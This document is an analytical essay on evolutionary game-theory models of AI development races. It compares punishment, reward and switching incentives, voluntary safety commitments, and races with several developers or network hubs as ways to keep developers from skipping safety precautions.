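Han and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Punishment usually suppressed unsafe development at least as well as reward, and it could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Reward did better only when it slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more, as in the last row.

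In that row, punishment stops both developers. A single punisher among unsafe developers gains nothing from this and has to spread by luck until it meets enough other punishers, so its chance of taking over is about one in 530. A single rewarder also starts at a disadvantage, but two rewarders earn so much when they meet that a single rewarder's chance of taking over is about one in 135. In the first row, a punisher overtakes every unsafe rival it meets, so it has an advantage from the start and takes over about four times in ten.

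Both incentives are weaker than their thresholds suggest. At a risk of 0.6, the expensive reward is well above its threshold of 0.44, yet the population spends more than 99% of its time unsafe. At that risk, a single unsafe developer has a 1 in 9 chance of taking over an always-safe population, while a single rewarder has about a 1 in 3,750 chance of taking over an unsafe population. Equal slowing of 1.125 has a threshold of 0.56, but at a risk of 0.7 it leaves developers unsafe 94% of the time.

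Stronger selection makes it harder for a strategy to spread by luck. If selection is ten times as strong, developers are unsafe 96% of the time under the punishment in the last row and less than 0.1% of the time under the reward. The punishment in the middle row then has no visible effect. Unlike the efficient punishment, an inefficient one relies on luck to work, so it is a weak basis for policy even though it can help in the model.

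### What happens when the risk is low

Effective punishment also works where developers would be better off without it. This table uses the incentive with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1 at three levels of risk.

| Setback risk | Unsafe with no incentive | Unsafe with punishers | Unsafe with rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 0.2% | 46% |

At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 69 each and two safe ones earn 51 each. A punisher that meets an unsafe developer earns about 72 because it wins the whole prize. Punishment therefore spreads, and once punishers have replaced the unsafe developers, the average payoff has fallen from 69 to 53. With rewards, the average stays at 69 because unsafe development still earns more.

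Punishment by an institution can also cause over-regulation. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues let an outside body slow every violator without slowing its rival, and this suppressed unsafe development even when the risk was low. Halving the slowdown from 1 to 0.5 reduced this over-regulation but made the punishment less effective in the dilemma region.

In simpler games too, the incentive that produces the most cooperation often doesn't leave people best off. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) compares peer rewards and punishments in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward gave higher social welfare in most cases. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*.

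A reward that speeds developers up benefits them because they reach the prize sooner. Two rewarders advancing at 2.5 times the normal speed finish in about 40 rounds instead of 100. Whether anyone else benefits depends on how the extra rounds would have been used. In Gan's model of three laboratories, delay gives safety research time to catch up with capability, so a designer who accepts that view may not want even careful developers to move that fast.

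### From the model to real instruments

The closest real equivalents of slowing a violator are refusals to supply computing power, share research or form a partnership. The punisher loses something by refusing, such as a customer or a partner's results. How much the refusal slows the violator depends mainly on whether someone else will supply the same thing. If progress were proportional to computing power, a developer moving 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival would have to lose a third of its computing power to fall back to the rival's speed. A single supplier's refusal is unlikely to achieve that if the violator can turn to another supplier.

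The refusal must also come early. In the model, a punisher sees every violation and responds in the next round. If the violation went unnoticed for 20 rounds, the violator would be 10 steps ahead, and a safe rival could catch up only if the violator's speed fell by more than 0.625, compared with about 0.5 when the response is immediate. After 50 rounds, the speed would have to fall by more than 1, and after 67 the violator would have won.

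Competitors may also misuse the power to slow each other down. A punisher with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1 earns 50 per round from the prize when it races a safe rival and 70 when it races a violator. It would therefore gain by having a safe rival treated as unsafe. This can't happen in the model because only safe developers punish and they always identify violators correctly. In practice, a developer that asks a supplier to cut off its rival should have to convince someone who doesn't profit from the decision.

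Shared safety tools are probably the most promising way to help compliers. A developer can give away software for testing a model without slowing its own progress much, so the tool can speed up the recipient far more than it slows the giver. Unlike the model's rewarders, such a tool also helps a safe developer that faces an unsafe rival. Suppose a tool raises safe speed from 1 to 1.2. An unsafe developer is then only 1.25 times as fast as a safe one, and the upper boundary of the dilemma region falls from 0.78 to 0.73. At a risk of 0.75, safe development would prevail without any further incentive. The lower boundary also falls, from 0.33 to 0.20, because developing safely now means giving up less speed.

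Compute grants are larger and easier to measure. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Beijing's municipal government gives 100 million yuan a year in compute subsidies to firms involved in large-scale AI model services. Shenzhen gives 500 million, covering up to half of a firm's compute costs. The paper analyses such subsidies as a way to benefit consumers through lower prices. A grant would reward safety only if it depended on the recipient's precautions and stopped if the recipient abandoned them.

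Subsidizing a developer for its good intentions is riskier than attaching a condition to the subsidy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically improves overall safety more than subsidizing those competitors. If the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often reduces safety. The paper also finds that making computing power more expensive for everyone improves safety among similar developers only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. Evidence for raising the price for everyone is therefore not evidence for cutting off a violator, or vice versa.

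Faster approval is useful only where developers need approval. Han and colleagues observe in their paper on commitments that a vaccine developer must satisfy the authorities before it can earn the prize, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system without approval.

### Which to choose when the risk is uncertain

Han and colleagues recommend punishment when a designer can establish early that the risk is high, and reward when the risk is unclear. They give aircraft, medical products and biotechnology as examples of fields where strong sanctions may be appropriate. For new technologies whose risks become known only through use, they consider rewards the safer choice because rewards do not suppress fast development that is worth its risk.

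A reward is safer only in that it does little harm if the risk turns out to be low, and it may also do little good if the risk turns out to be high. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. With the cheap incentive, developers earn an average of 52 under punishment and 50 under reward, which has no effect at either risk. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.75, they earn an average of 52 under punishment and 53 under reward. In both cases, the choice makes little difference to the developers' own average earnings.

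Harm to outsiders favours punishment over rewards, because punishment greatly reduces unsafe development even at a risk of 0.1. When the risk is uncertain, rewards are therefore most suitable if accidents mainly hurt the developer that causes them and delay does real harm to users.

Two other papers could change this choice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to competing firms. In this setting, audits and fines raise investment in safety without extra public money, but they also reduce profits and might slow adoption. Slower adoption matters more if the technology is valuable and fairly safe. Punishment may also provoke the conduct it is meant to stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links participants' unsafe choices to their position in the race, and slowing a developer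 down makes it more likely to be behind.

### Punishing only broken promises

Under the rule above, a designer must judge the risk before choosing an instrument. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues propose a scheme that doesn't require this judgment. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safe development, and the commitment takes effect only if its rival agrees. A developer that agrees and then skips precautions can be slowed down, but one that never agreed can develop as fast as it likes without punishment.

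A developer using the important strategy in their model commits if its rival does, keeps its promise and punishes a rival that breaks one. If the rival refuses to commit, the developer also develops unsafely, which removes the disadvantage that a lone safe developer usually has. At a risk of 0.6, two developers using this strategy earn 51 each, less any cost of making the commitment. Against a rival that refuses, each earns 31, the same as any two unsafe developers. A developer therefore loses little by offering to commit and can gain about 20.

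At a risk of 0.1, the same comparison favours refusing. Two committed developers earn 51 each, while any pair without a commitment earns 69. Developers that refuse therefore spread, and nobody punishes them for it. The developers' own choices follow their joint interest on both sides of the lower boundary, so nobody has to estimate where it is. In the simulations, honest unsafe developers prevailed at low risk, committed punishers prevailed in the first part of the dilemma region, and developers that were safe without any commitment prevailed at higher risks. The results were similar when an institution, rather than the competitor, punished broken promises.

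The scheme still depends on effective punishment. When punishment was inefficient, some developers promised to be safe and then cheated. A competitor or an institution must also be able to tell whether a developer has kept its promise, though it needs to check only those that made one.

The larger problem is that developers opt out exactly when unsafe development is better for them. If their accidents would harm other people, a designer may want them to develop safely at those levels of risk too, and a commitment they can refuse doesn't protect the public. In such cases, the designer must still estimate the risk or punish violators whether or not they made a commitment.

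## Combining reward and punishment

A provider can save money by starting with rewards, which are cheap while few developers comply, and switching to punishments once violators are few enough to punish cheaply.

With ten developers, an incentive of 31 per round exceeds the payoff gap in the running example at every level of compliance. At this incentive and an efficiency of 1, the provider spends the following amounts per round.

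| Compliers | Reward only | Punishment only | Switch at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 279 | 31 |
| 5 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 9 | 279 | 31 | 31 |

The provider that switches rewards compliers when five or fewer developers comply, and punishes violators when six or more do. It never spends more than 155 in a round, whereas rewards alone cost 310 when everyone complies and punishments alone cost 310 when nobody does. If the number of compliers rises by one each round from one to nine, switching costs 775 in total, while using only rewards or only punishments costs 1,395.

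### The switching rule

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) shows that such a switch is also the best use of a fixed budget. In its public goods game, an institution has a budget of nδ for each group of n players. It spends a share w on rewards, split equally among contributors, and the rest on punishments, split equally among non-contributors. With fewer recipients, each incentive is larger, but total spending stays the same.

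If a share x of a large population contributes, a player who refuses to contribute gains

gap − δ × [w × a × (1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/x + (1 − w) × b × (1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x)],

where a and b are the efficiencies of reward and punishment. The expression changes linearly with w, so the best choice is always to spend the whole budget on one instrument. Reward has the larger effect when contributors are scarce and punishment when they are common. With equal efficiencies, the institution should switch when half the population contributes. If punishment is 1.5 times as efficient as reward, it should switch at 38%. The switching point doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on how much the pot multiplies contributions.

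In one example, players meet in groups of five, a contribution costs 1 and the pot doubles, which gives a gap of 0.6. Rewards alone or punishments alone need a budget of at least 0.60 per player to bring a population from almost no contributors to full contribution, but the switching scheme needs only 0.31. With budgets between 0.12 and 0.60, rewards alone produce a lasting mixture of contributors and non-contributors, while punishments alone can preserve full contribution but can't establish it when almost no one contributes.

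Chen and colleagues also compare total spending over time. The switching scheme is the cheapest way to establish cooperation. If a single defector then appears, restoring cooperation with this scheme costs about as much as with punishment alone. Restoring it with rewards costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much, because the institution keeps paying everyone else. That ratio grows with the population, so it would be far smaller for a handful of laboratories.

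The scheme also worked on a grid of 10,000 players who interacted only with their neighbours, with the institution reacting to local compliance. A budget of 0.22 per player was enough for full cooperation there, but not if it was spent only on rewards. Rewards first produced scattered clusters of contributors, and punishment then let these clusters expand. Switching suddenly from rewards to punishment worked better than shifting gradually in proportion to compliance. The main results held when the neighbourhood size, population size or imitation rule changed, and when players or the institution made errors. In all these versions, however, players imitate each other and do not plan around the switch.

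### Why populations move from reward to punishment

Populations can make a similar move without an institution to plan it. In *Incentives and opportunism*, Hilbe and Sigmund (2010) let two traits evolve in public goods games: opportunism, a player's readiness to be swayed by incentives, and trust, the tendency to cooperate without information about the other players. When both rewards and punishments are available, the population ends up punishing defectors, and players cooperate except when they can get away with defecting.

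Rewarding becomes more expensive as cooperation spreads and punishing becomes cheaper, which helps explain why the switch goes from reward to punishment. Chen and colleagues cite this work as support for using rewards to start cooperation among defectors. They also note that participants in experiments tend to switch for the opposite reason, turning to punishment when contributions fall.

### What a mixture saves

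Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, calculate the cost of a mixed scheme in donation and public goods games. Their institution knows how many of the N players comply and uses whichever instrument is cheaper at that moment. The expected cost has the same form as the separate cost functions:

E_mix = θ × Σ (expected steps with i compliers) × min(i/a, (N − i)/b).

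The institution therefore rewards compliers while their share is below a/(a + b) and punishes violators when that share is higher. It switches at one half if reward and punishment are equally efficient, and at one third if punishment is twice as efficient as reward.

The saving grows with the number of players. The table gives the cost of moving from one compliant player to full compliance when selection is very strong, the incentive exceeds the gap and both efficiencies are 1. Reward alone and punishment alone cost the same on this path.

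| Players | One instrument | Mixture | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5θ | 9θ | 33% |
| 10 | 283θ | 129θ | 54% |
| 100 | 51,800θ | 13,800θ | 73% |

With 100 players, the mixture costs about 6,900θ and punishment alone about 25,900θ, averaged over episodes that start with a single complier and those that start with a single violator. The saving comes from the episodes that start with a single complier. Once everyone complies, the mixture works like punishment alone and saves almost nothing.

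Selection intensity changes the total cost more than it changes the proportional saving. When selection is very weak, the average costs in a population of 100 are about twice as high, but the mixture still saves 73%. As with rewards alone, a larger incentive can lower the total cost if selection is strong enough. In a three-player donation game where helping costs 1 and gives the other player 2, the critical selection intensity above which this can happen is 3.67 for the mixture, compared with about 5.5 for rewards alone. At an intensity of 10, the smallest incentive that reaches 70% cooperation is 2.04, with a total cost of 18.1. Increasing the incentive to 2.30 lowers the total cost to 16.3 and raises cooperation above 99%. Duong and colleagues prove that this critical intensity exists when the two efficiencies are equal, and conjecture that it also exists when they differ.

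The mixture never costs more than the cheaper of the two fixed schemes, but it can cost the same. This happens when one instrument is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, because the institution then uses only that instrument. The paper's explanation of this result swaps the two cases, but its formulas are correct. Punishment would have to be 99 times as efficient as reward to make rewards redundant with 100 developers, but only twice as efficient with three. Fines could easily be more than twice as efficient, since they cost the institution little. If an institution can already fine three developers, adding cash rewards would probably not save money. Rewards would still be useful if the institution can't yet impose fines or if developers can't pay them.

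### Both incentives in a race

Chen and colleagues tested their switching rule only in public goods games, and Duong and colleagues derived their costs only for games with a constant payoff gap. In a race, the payoff gap shrinks as compliance spreads, from about 30 to 10 in the running example. That should suit a switching scheme, because the provider would give the largest rewards when few developers qualify and could use smaller punishments later. But this is an inference from the payoffs, and the only result from the race model so far is for incentives that competitors give each other.

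That result comes from Han and colleagues, who put punishers and rewarders into the same population as always-safe and always-unsafe developers. Unsafe development was about as common as with punishers alone, because punishers accept rewarders' help and give none in return, so they replace rewarders just as always-safe developers do.

The next table adds the mixed population to the earlier comparison at a setback risk of 0.75. It gives the long-run share of time spent in unsafe development.

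| Cost in own speed | Effect on the rival's speed | Punishers only | Rewarders only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2% | 46% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 92% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 31% | 20% | 9% |

In the first two rows, adding rewarders to punishers changes almost nothing. In the last row, the combination does better than either alone. With this incentive, rewarders take over an unsafe population more easily than punishers do. Other safe developers then replace the rewarders, and about half the time the replacements are punishers, which unsafe developers can't displace. The switching scheme similarly uses rewards to start the change and punishment to protect it.

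Adding rewarders doesn't prevent over-regulation. At a setback risk of 0.1, the incentive in the first row suppresses unsafe development just as much with rewarders as without them.

### Supporting the developers who enforce

An institution can also reward or punish the players who themselves reward or punish others. Nguyen and colleagues simulate this in their paper on the co-evolution of reward and punishment, using a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders. The institution adds 1 to the payoff of the groups it rewards or subtracts 1 from the payoff of those it punishes.

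| Target | Cooperation if the institution rewards the target | Cooperation if the institution punishes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | No better than without an institution | Not simulated |
| Defectors | Not simulated | Highest of all punishment policies |
| Punishers | High | Close to zero |
| Rewarders | Lower than when it rewards punishers | Below the level without an institution |
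| Punishers and rewarders | Highest of all reward policies | Close to zero |

Rewarding plain cooperators fails because they do nothing to restrain defectors. Punishing the punishers does the most damage to cooperation, since it makes cooperating less profitable for them and removes the pressure on defectors. An authority might do this unintentionally, for instance by treating private sanctions as vigilantism. In an AI race, the equivalent would be penalising a laboratory for refusing to share research with an unsafe rival.

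The choice of target mattered only when the players' own incentives were strong. When a player had to give up 0.6 to change another's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation collapsed under every policy. When giving up 0.6 changed the other's payoff by 3, the policies gave different results, but punishing defectors still preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation.

Supporting punishers costs an institution little when compliance is high. In the version without a grid, a punisher earns less than a plain cooperator by the cost of punishing multiplied by the share of defectors, and a rewarder earns less by the cost of rewarding multiplied by the share of cooperators. If both costs are 0.6 and 10% of players defect, the institution must give each punisher 0.06 and each rewarder 0.54 to make up the difference.

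Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend rewards for rewarders where the budget allows, because peer reward is better for welfare. They also recommend punishing defectors but not either kind of enforcer. A designer whose main concern is preventing accidents has more reason to support punishers, who did more for cooperation.

Subsidizing punishers would also help in the race model, where always-safe developers can otherwise replace them by chance. In the example where punishing reduces each side's speed by 1, developers are unsafe 49% of the time. A subsidy of 1 per round for each punisher lowers this to 28%, and a subsidy of 5 lowers it to 0.3%. But in a safe population, punishers and always-safe developers behave identically, so any safe developer could claim the subsidy. The institution would need to tie the subsidy to something observable, such as a binding promise not to supply violators.

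Another way to combine reward and punishment is to reward developers for joining a safety agreement and punish those who break it. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) finds that reward produces more cooperation than punishment when the budget is large enough, because players who never commit aren't punished. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) model firms choosing technologies and divide a fixed budget between incentives for joining and for compliance. In one of their games, spending about a fifth of the budget on rewards for joining helped slightly when the institution punished breaches. When it rewarded compliance instead, moving any money to joining reduced coordination. Neither paper models a race, and a payment for joining could attract developers who intend to break the agreement.

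### How switching can fail

If developers look ahead, compliance may stall just before the provider switches from reward to punishment. Suppose five of the ten developers in the first example comply and receive 31 each per round. If a sixth complies, it gives up about 19 per round and receives nothing, because the provider then stops the rewards. If it stays unsafe, the provider remains in its reward phase and doesn't punish it, so it has no reason to comply. The first five also have a reason to keep it from complying, because they would lose rewards totaling 155 per round.

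The provider can avoid this by basing its treatment of each developer on what the other nine do. It rewards a developer for complying if fewer than half of the others comply, and punishes a developer for violating if more than half of the others comply. Every developer then gains 31 by complying, whatever the others do. The provider pays for both rewards and punishments only when exactly five of the ten comply, and that round costs it 310 instead of 155.

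Before the scheme starts, a developer that expects a reward only for new compliers may also postpone precautions it would have taken anyway. Rewarding existing compliers from the beginning removes this incentive to wait, but some of the reward then goes to precautions that developers would have taken without it.

A second danger is that developers won't believe they will be punished later. When the rewards stop at half compliance, the payoff gap is still about 20, so a threatened punishment of 31 outweighs it only if developers think the chance of punishment is above 65%. At full compliance, 32% is enough. The threat therefore has to be most credible just after the switch, when the institution may not yet have punished anyone. The institution could continue the rewards until compliance is well above half, but rewarding seven compliers costs 217 per round, compared with 93 for punishing the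 other three.

Slightly miscounting compliers near the halfway point adds little to the total cost, because reward and punishment cost about the same there. With six compliers, mistakenly using rewards costs 186, while punishment would cost 124. With nine, the same mistake costs 279 instead of 31.

Hidden violations are more serious because they always make compliance look higher than it is. Suppose four developers comply, three violate openly and three secretly. The institution counts seven compliers, stops the rewards and punishes only the three open violators. The four real compliers now earn less than the three secret violators, so they have a reason to do the same. An institution that relies on developers' own reports could therefore switch from rewards to punishments too early and so reduce compliance.

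## Designing for more than two competitors

As more developers join a race, each gets a smaller share of the prize if they all develop safely, but a lone violator still takes the whole prize. The gain from violating therefore grows with the number of competitors. Rewards have to match that larger gain for every developer, whereas a well-chosen threat of punishment may need to target only one.

### The race with several developers

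In the supplement to their first race paper, Han and colleagues extend the model from two developers to N. The developers still split the market benefit in proportion to their speeds, and those who finish first share the prize. If v of the developers are unsafe, the prize is worth the following to each developer per round:

safe: B/(NW) if v = 0, and nothing otherwise

unsafe: (1 − p_r) × sB/(vW).

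In the running example, the prize is worth 100 per round in a safe race, the speed advantage is 1.5 and the setback risk is 0.6. Violators then share an expected 60 per round, however many there are. The table leaves out market income and the safety cost, which would change the gaps by less than 1.

| Developers | Payoff if all are safe | Gap if all others are safe | Gap if all others are unsafe | Cost of rewarding everyone |
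|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 6 | 500 |

Keeping five developers safe takes 200 per round in rewards, twice the value of the prize. Safety raises their combined payoff by 40 per round, from 60 to 100, so the programme benefits the provider and developers as a group only if less than 40 is lost in delivering the 200. Efficiency must therefore exceed 0.83, compared with 0.33 for two developers.

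The number of competitors also affects when the required incentive is largest. With two developers, the first to comply needs the larger incentive because its rival is still unsafe. With four or more, a developer needs the largest incentive when everyone else already complies. In a race of five, the required incentive is 12 if the other four are unsafe, and rises to 15, 20, 30 and 40 as they become safe one by one. An incentive of 13 would therefore persuade one of five unsafe developers to comply, but would be too small to persuade a second.

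Partial compliance achieves very little in this model. If four of five developers are safe, the fifth wins the whole prize at the same setback risk as before. Full compliance is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of complying, two developers both comply 81% of the time, but five all comply only 59% of the time.

The dilemma region grows for the same reason. Its lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because safe and unsafe groups both divide the prize by N. The upper boundary rises to

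p_r = 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is now 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With a speed advantage of 1.5, safety prevails without an incentive above a risk of 0.78 for two developers, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. In the published version of their paper on commitments, Han and colleagues write that the region where safety prevails unaided disappears as participants are added. By the formula it only shrinks, but for a designer the difference hardly matters.

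A designer who doesn't know the risk can still use an upper limit on the incentive, as in the two-developer race. The largest gap in the dilemma region is (1 − 1/N) × B/W, which is 50 for two developers and 80 for five.

In a long race, the number of developers affects whether safety is worth its cost to them. The market benefit is fixed, so each newcomer takes a share of it while paying the full cost of precautions. With a market benefit of b = 4 and a safety cost of c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and four earn nothing. N developers jointly prefer safety when the risk exceeds Nc/b, which is 0.5 for two, 0.75 for three and 1 for four. This result depends on the assumption that newcomers don't enlarge the market. Still, it suggests that developers could cheaply keep the threshold from rising with their number by sharing one set of safety tests and splitting the cost.

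### Threats that tip a group

A regulator with little capacity to punish can face two stable outcomes. Widespread compliance lasts because the regulator can punish the occasional violator, but widespread violation also lasts because each violator is unlikely to be punished. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, show that concentrating punishment can move a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance with less capacity than random enforcement requires.

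In the race of five developers, the regulator can punish one violator per round, lowering that violator's payoff by 50. It can choose the violator at random, or it can punish the first violator on a published list, as in the earlier example with three developers.

| Violators, including the developer deciding | Gain from violating | Expected punishment if the choice is random | Punishment for the first violator on the list |
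|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Under random enforcement, a developer does better by violating unless everyone else complies. Five unsafe developers therefore stay unsafe, although the same punishment would keep five safe developers safe. With the list, each developer in turn faces the full punishment of 50, so all five comply. The regulator needs a punishment of just over 40 with the list and over 60 with random enforcement.

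This works even if developers look only at their present situation and react after being punished. A regulator would then punish at most a few times, once for each developer that doesn't anticipate its turn.

This approach works only if three demanding conditions hold. First, the punishment must exceed the largest gap, which arises at the end of the process. With a punishment of 35, four developers would comply, but the fifth would not and would win the prize. Second, the regulator must reliably catch the first violator on the list. If the punishment is 50, the chance of detection must be above 80%. Third, the developers must believe that the regulator will keep to its list even when the first name is a powerful company. Drawing the order by lot before the race would make it harder to accuse the regulator of favouritism. Kleiman and Kilmer also find that warnings make concentrated enforcement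 more effective, and a warning costs almost nothing.

### Whom to target when developers differ

So far all developers have had the same rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network. Each developer runs a separate two-party race against every neighbour, adds up its payoffs, and may copy a neighbour that earns more. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely differ from those of a fully mixed population. On scale-free networks, where a few developers, called hubs, have very many neighbours and most have few, unsafe development is much less common in the dilemma region.

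The payoffs in the running example help explain this. A safe hub in 20 races, with three safe rivals and 17 unsafe ones, earns 3 × 51 + 17 × 0.6, or about 163 per round. An unsafe rival with only two races earns at most 122, so it tends to copy the hub. Each rival that does so raises the hub's earnings further. An unsafe hub, by contrast, earns less as its safe rivals copy it, because its earnings from each of those races fall from 61 to 31.

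Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, which have the most links. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.5, fixing the hubs as safe sharply reduces unsafe development among the rest. Adding moderately connected developers helps less, and the effect soon levels off. At a risk of 0.1, where the developers would do better to be unsafe, fixing the hubs reduces unsafe development much more gradually. Targeting hubs therefore carries a smaller danger of over-regulation than efficiently punishing every violator. Giving the fixed developers extra money or speed does not make up for fixing too few of them.

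Long races are more sensitive to how hubs behave. In a population of 1,000, holding only the largest hub to safe development was usually enough to make everyone safe, even at risk levels where the developers would have earned more by being unsafe.

These results depend on adding up payoffs across races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total by its number of neighbours, the advantage of hubs almost vanishes. In the example above, the safe hub earns only about 8 per race, so a rival earning 61 per race has no reason to copy it. It is an open question whether real firms imitate the competitor with the largest total profit or the one with the best return per project.

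A hub is a developer that competes with many others that don't compete with each other, such as a company selling AI products in many separate markets. It need not be fast or rich. Parts of the wider industry may fit this description, but a handful of frontier laboratories that all race each other each have the same number of rivals, so none is a hub. In a single race of five, targeting only some developers can't replace full compliance, whichever ones are chosen, because any developer left out can win.

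### When only some need to contribute

Some safety problems can be solved without everyone complying. In the collective-risk game, which researchers mostly use to model climate action, each member of a group can contribute part of an endowment. If fewer than m members contribute, there is a probability r that everyone loses what they have left. An AI counterpart would be shared safety research that protects all laboratories once enough of them fund it.

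In one example from Duong and colleagues, groups have five members, each with an endowment of 1, and two members must contribute 0.1 each. If the chance of loss is 0.9, a contribution that brings the group up to two contributors raises that member's payoff by 0.8. Any other contribution costs the member 0.1 without changing the group's outcome. A designer could therefore name two contributors in advance. Each would know that the group depends on their contribution, and neither would need a reward if both trusted the other to contribute. An incentive slightly above 0.1 for whoever contributes would remove the need for trust, at least in a large population. Unlike in a short race, the cost of contributing is a good guide to the incentive needed, because members win no prize for holding back.

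Duong and colleagues simulate the cost of incentives in this game with 20 players. When selection is strong, the total cost rises, then falls, then rises again as the incentive grows, and the dip is more pronounced when the chance of loss is higher. The earlier cost formulas for very strong selection and an incentive larger than every gap also apply here.

Another of their games, the stag hunt, fits the high-risk end of the AI race. Each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects. The two-player race has this form at a setback risk of 0.7. In the simulations, the cost of an incentive in this game rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, because cooperation sustained itself once most players had switched to it. A provider in that part of the dilemma region should therefore plan a large, short programme instead of a small, lasting one. The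 calculation assumes that the provider always knows how many players cooperate and can reach all of them.

### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

In the model described earlier, where a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins every laboratory, Gan also finds that more competitors make each laboratory race harder. The threshold in the table is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a laboratory would accept another month of delay.

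| Laboratories | Threshold, in percentage points | Computing power for capability research | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Adding a fourth laboratory pushes research to the model's upper limit of 95%, with the remaining 5% going to safety. The figures are based on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race doesn't necessarily keep growing beyond three laboratories. The total danger still rises with each laboratory added, up to the five covered by Gan's calculations.

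Gan also lets one of the three laboratories slow down alone and works out how the other two respond.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe with one restrained | Probability if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the single laboratory achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of this comes from the danger the laboratory itself no longer adds. In the first row, the probability would have fallen from 75% to about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed at all. One laboratory's restraint therefore reduces the danger in Gan's model, whereas in the race model an unsafe rival takes the prize and the danger remains. Neither model gives reason to expect that rivals will slow down enough in response to match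 the effect of a common rule.

A voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to adopt the common pace would not last in Gan's model either, because each could still gain by speeding up again. Companies are more willing to sign pledges that require less. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such audits raised the share of computing power every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, and the laboratories put all the rest into capability research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

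### Joining and complying

An agreement has to pass two tests for each developer. Joining must pay at least as much as staying out:

payoff as a complying member ≥ payoff outside − penalty on outsiders.

Complying must also pay at least as much as joining and then cheating:

payoff as a complying member ≥ payoff from cheating − (chance of detection × penalty for cheating).

In the race of five, a complying member earns 20 if all comply. An outsider earns 60 if the others stay safe without it, so a penalty of 40 is necessary to make it join. If the agreement instead lapses when anyone refuses, the outsider earns only 12 in the race that follows, so it would rather join. Making the agreement conditional on everyone joining therefore deters refusal as a large penalty would, provided everyone believes that the others would race.

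The voluntary commitments described earlier, which Han and colleagues study, rest on such a condition between two developers. Their model includes five kinds of developer:

- The committed punisher, whose strategy is familiar from the earlier account, keeps its pledge, slows down cheats and develops unsafely if its rival refuses to pledge.
- The committed non-punisher does the same but never punishes.
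- The cheat pledges and then develops unsafely.
- The open refuser makes no pledge and develops unsafely.
- The safe refuser makes no pledge but is always safe.

The next table shows roughly what each earns per round against a committed punisher, using the earlier example of a punishment that lowers the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the cheat's by 1. The figures leave out the small cost of making a pledge.

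| Developer | Setback risk 0.6 | Setback risk 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher or non-punisher | 51 | 51 |
| Cheat | 1 | 2 |
| Open refuser | 31 | 69 |
| Safe refuser | 0.6 | 0.6 |

As before, keeping a pledge is the best choice at the higher risk, and refusing to pledge is best at the lower one. Cheating is a poor choice at both, so the scheme separates developers that want an agreement from those that don't.

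The scheme limits over-regulation because punishers have no right to slow a competitor that openly refuses to join. Ordinary punishers spread when risk is low because they gain by taking an unsafe rival's prize, and punishers under this scheme lose that gain.

The cost of pledging must stay below the gain from the agreement. At a risk of 0.6, two developers gain about 20 each, so even an expensive audit would leave them better off. The gain falls to about 5 each at a risk of 0.4 and only about 1 at 0.35, so agreements with high administrative costs will fail first near the lower boundary of the dilemma region.

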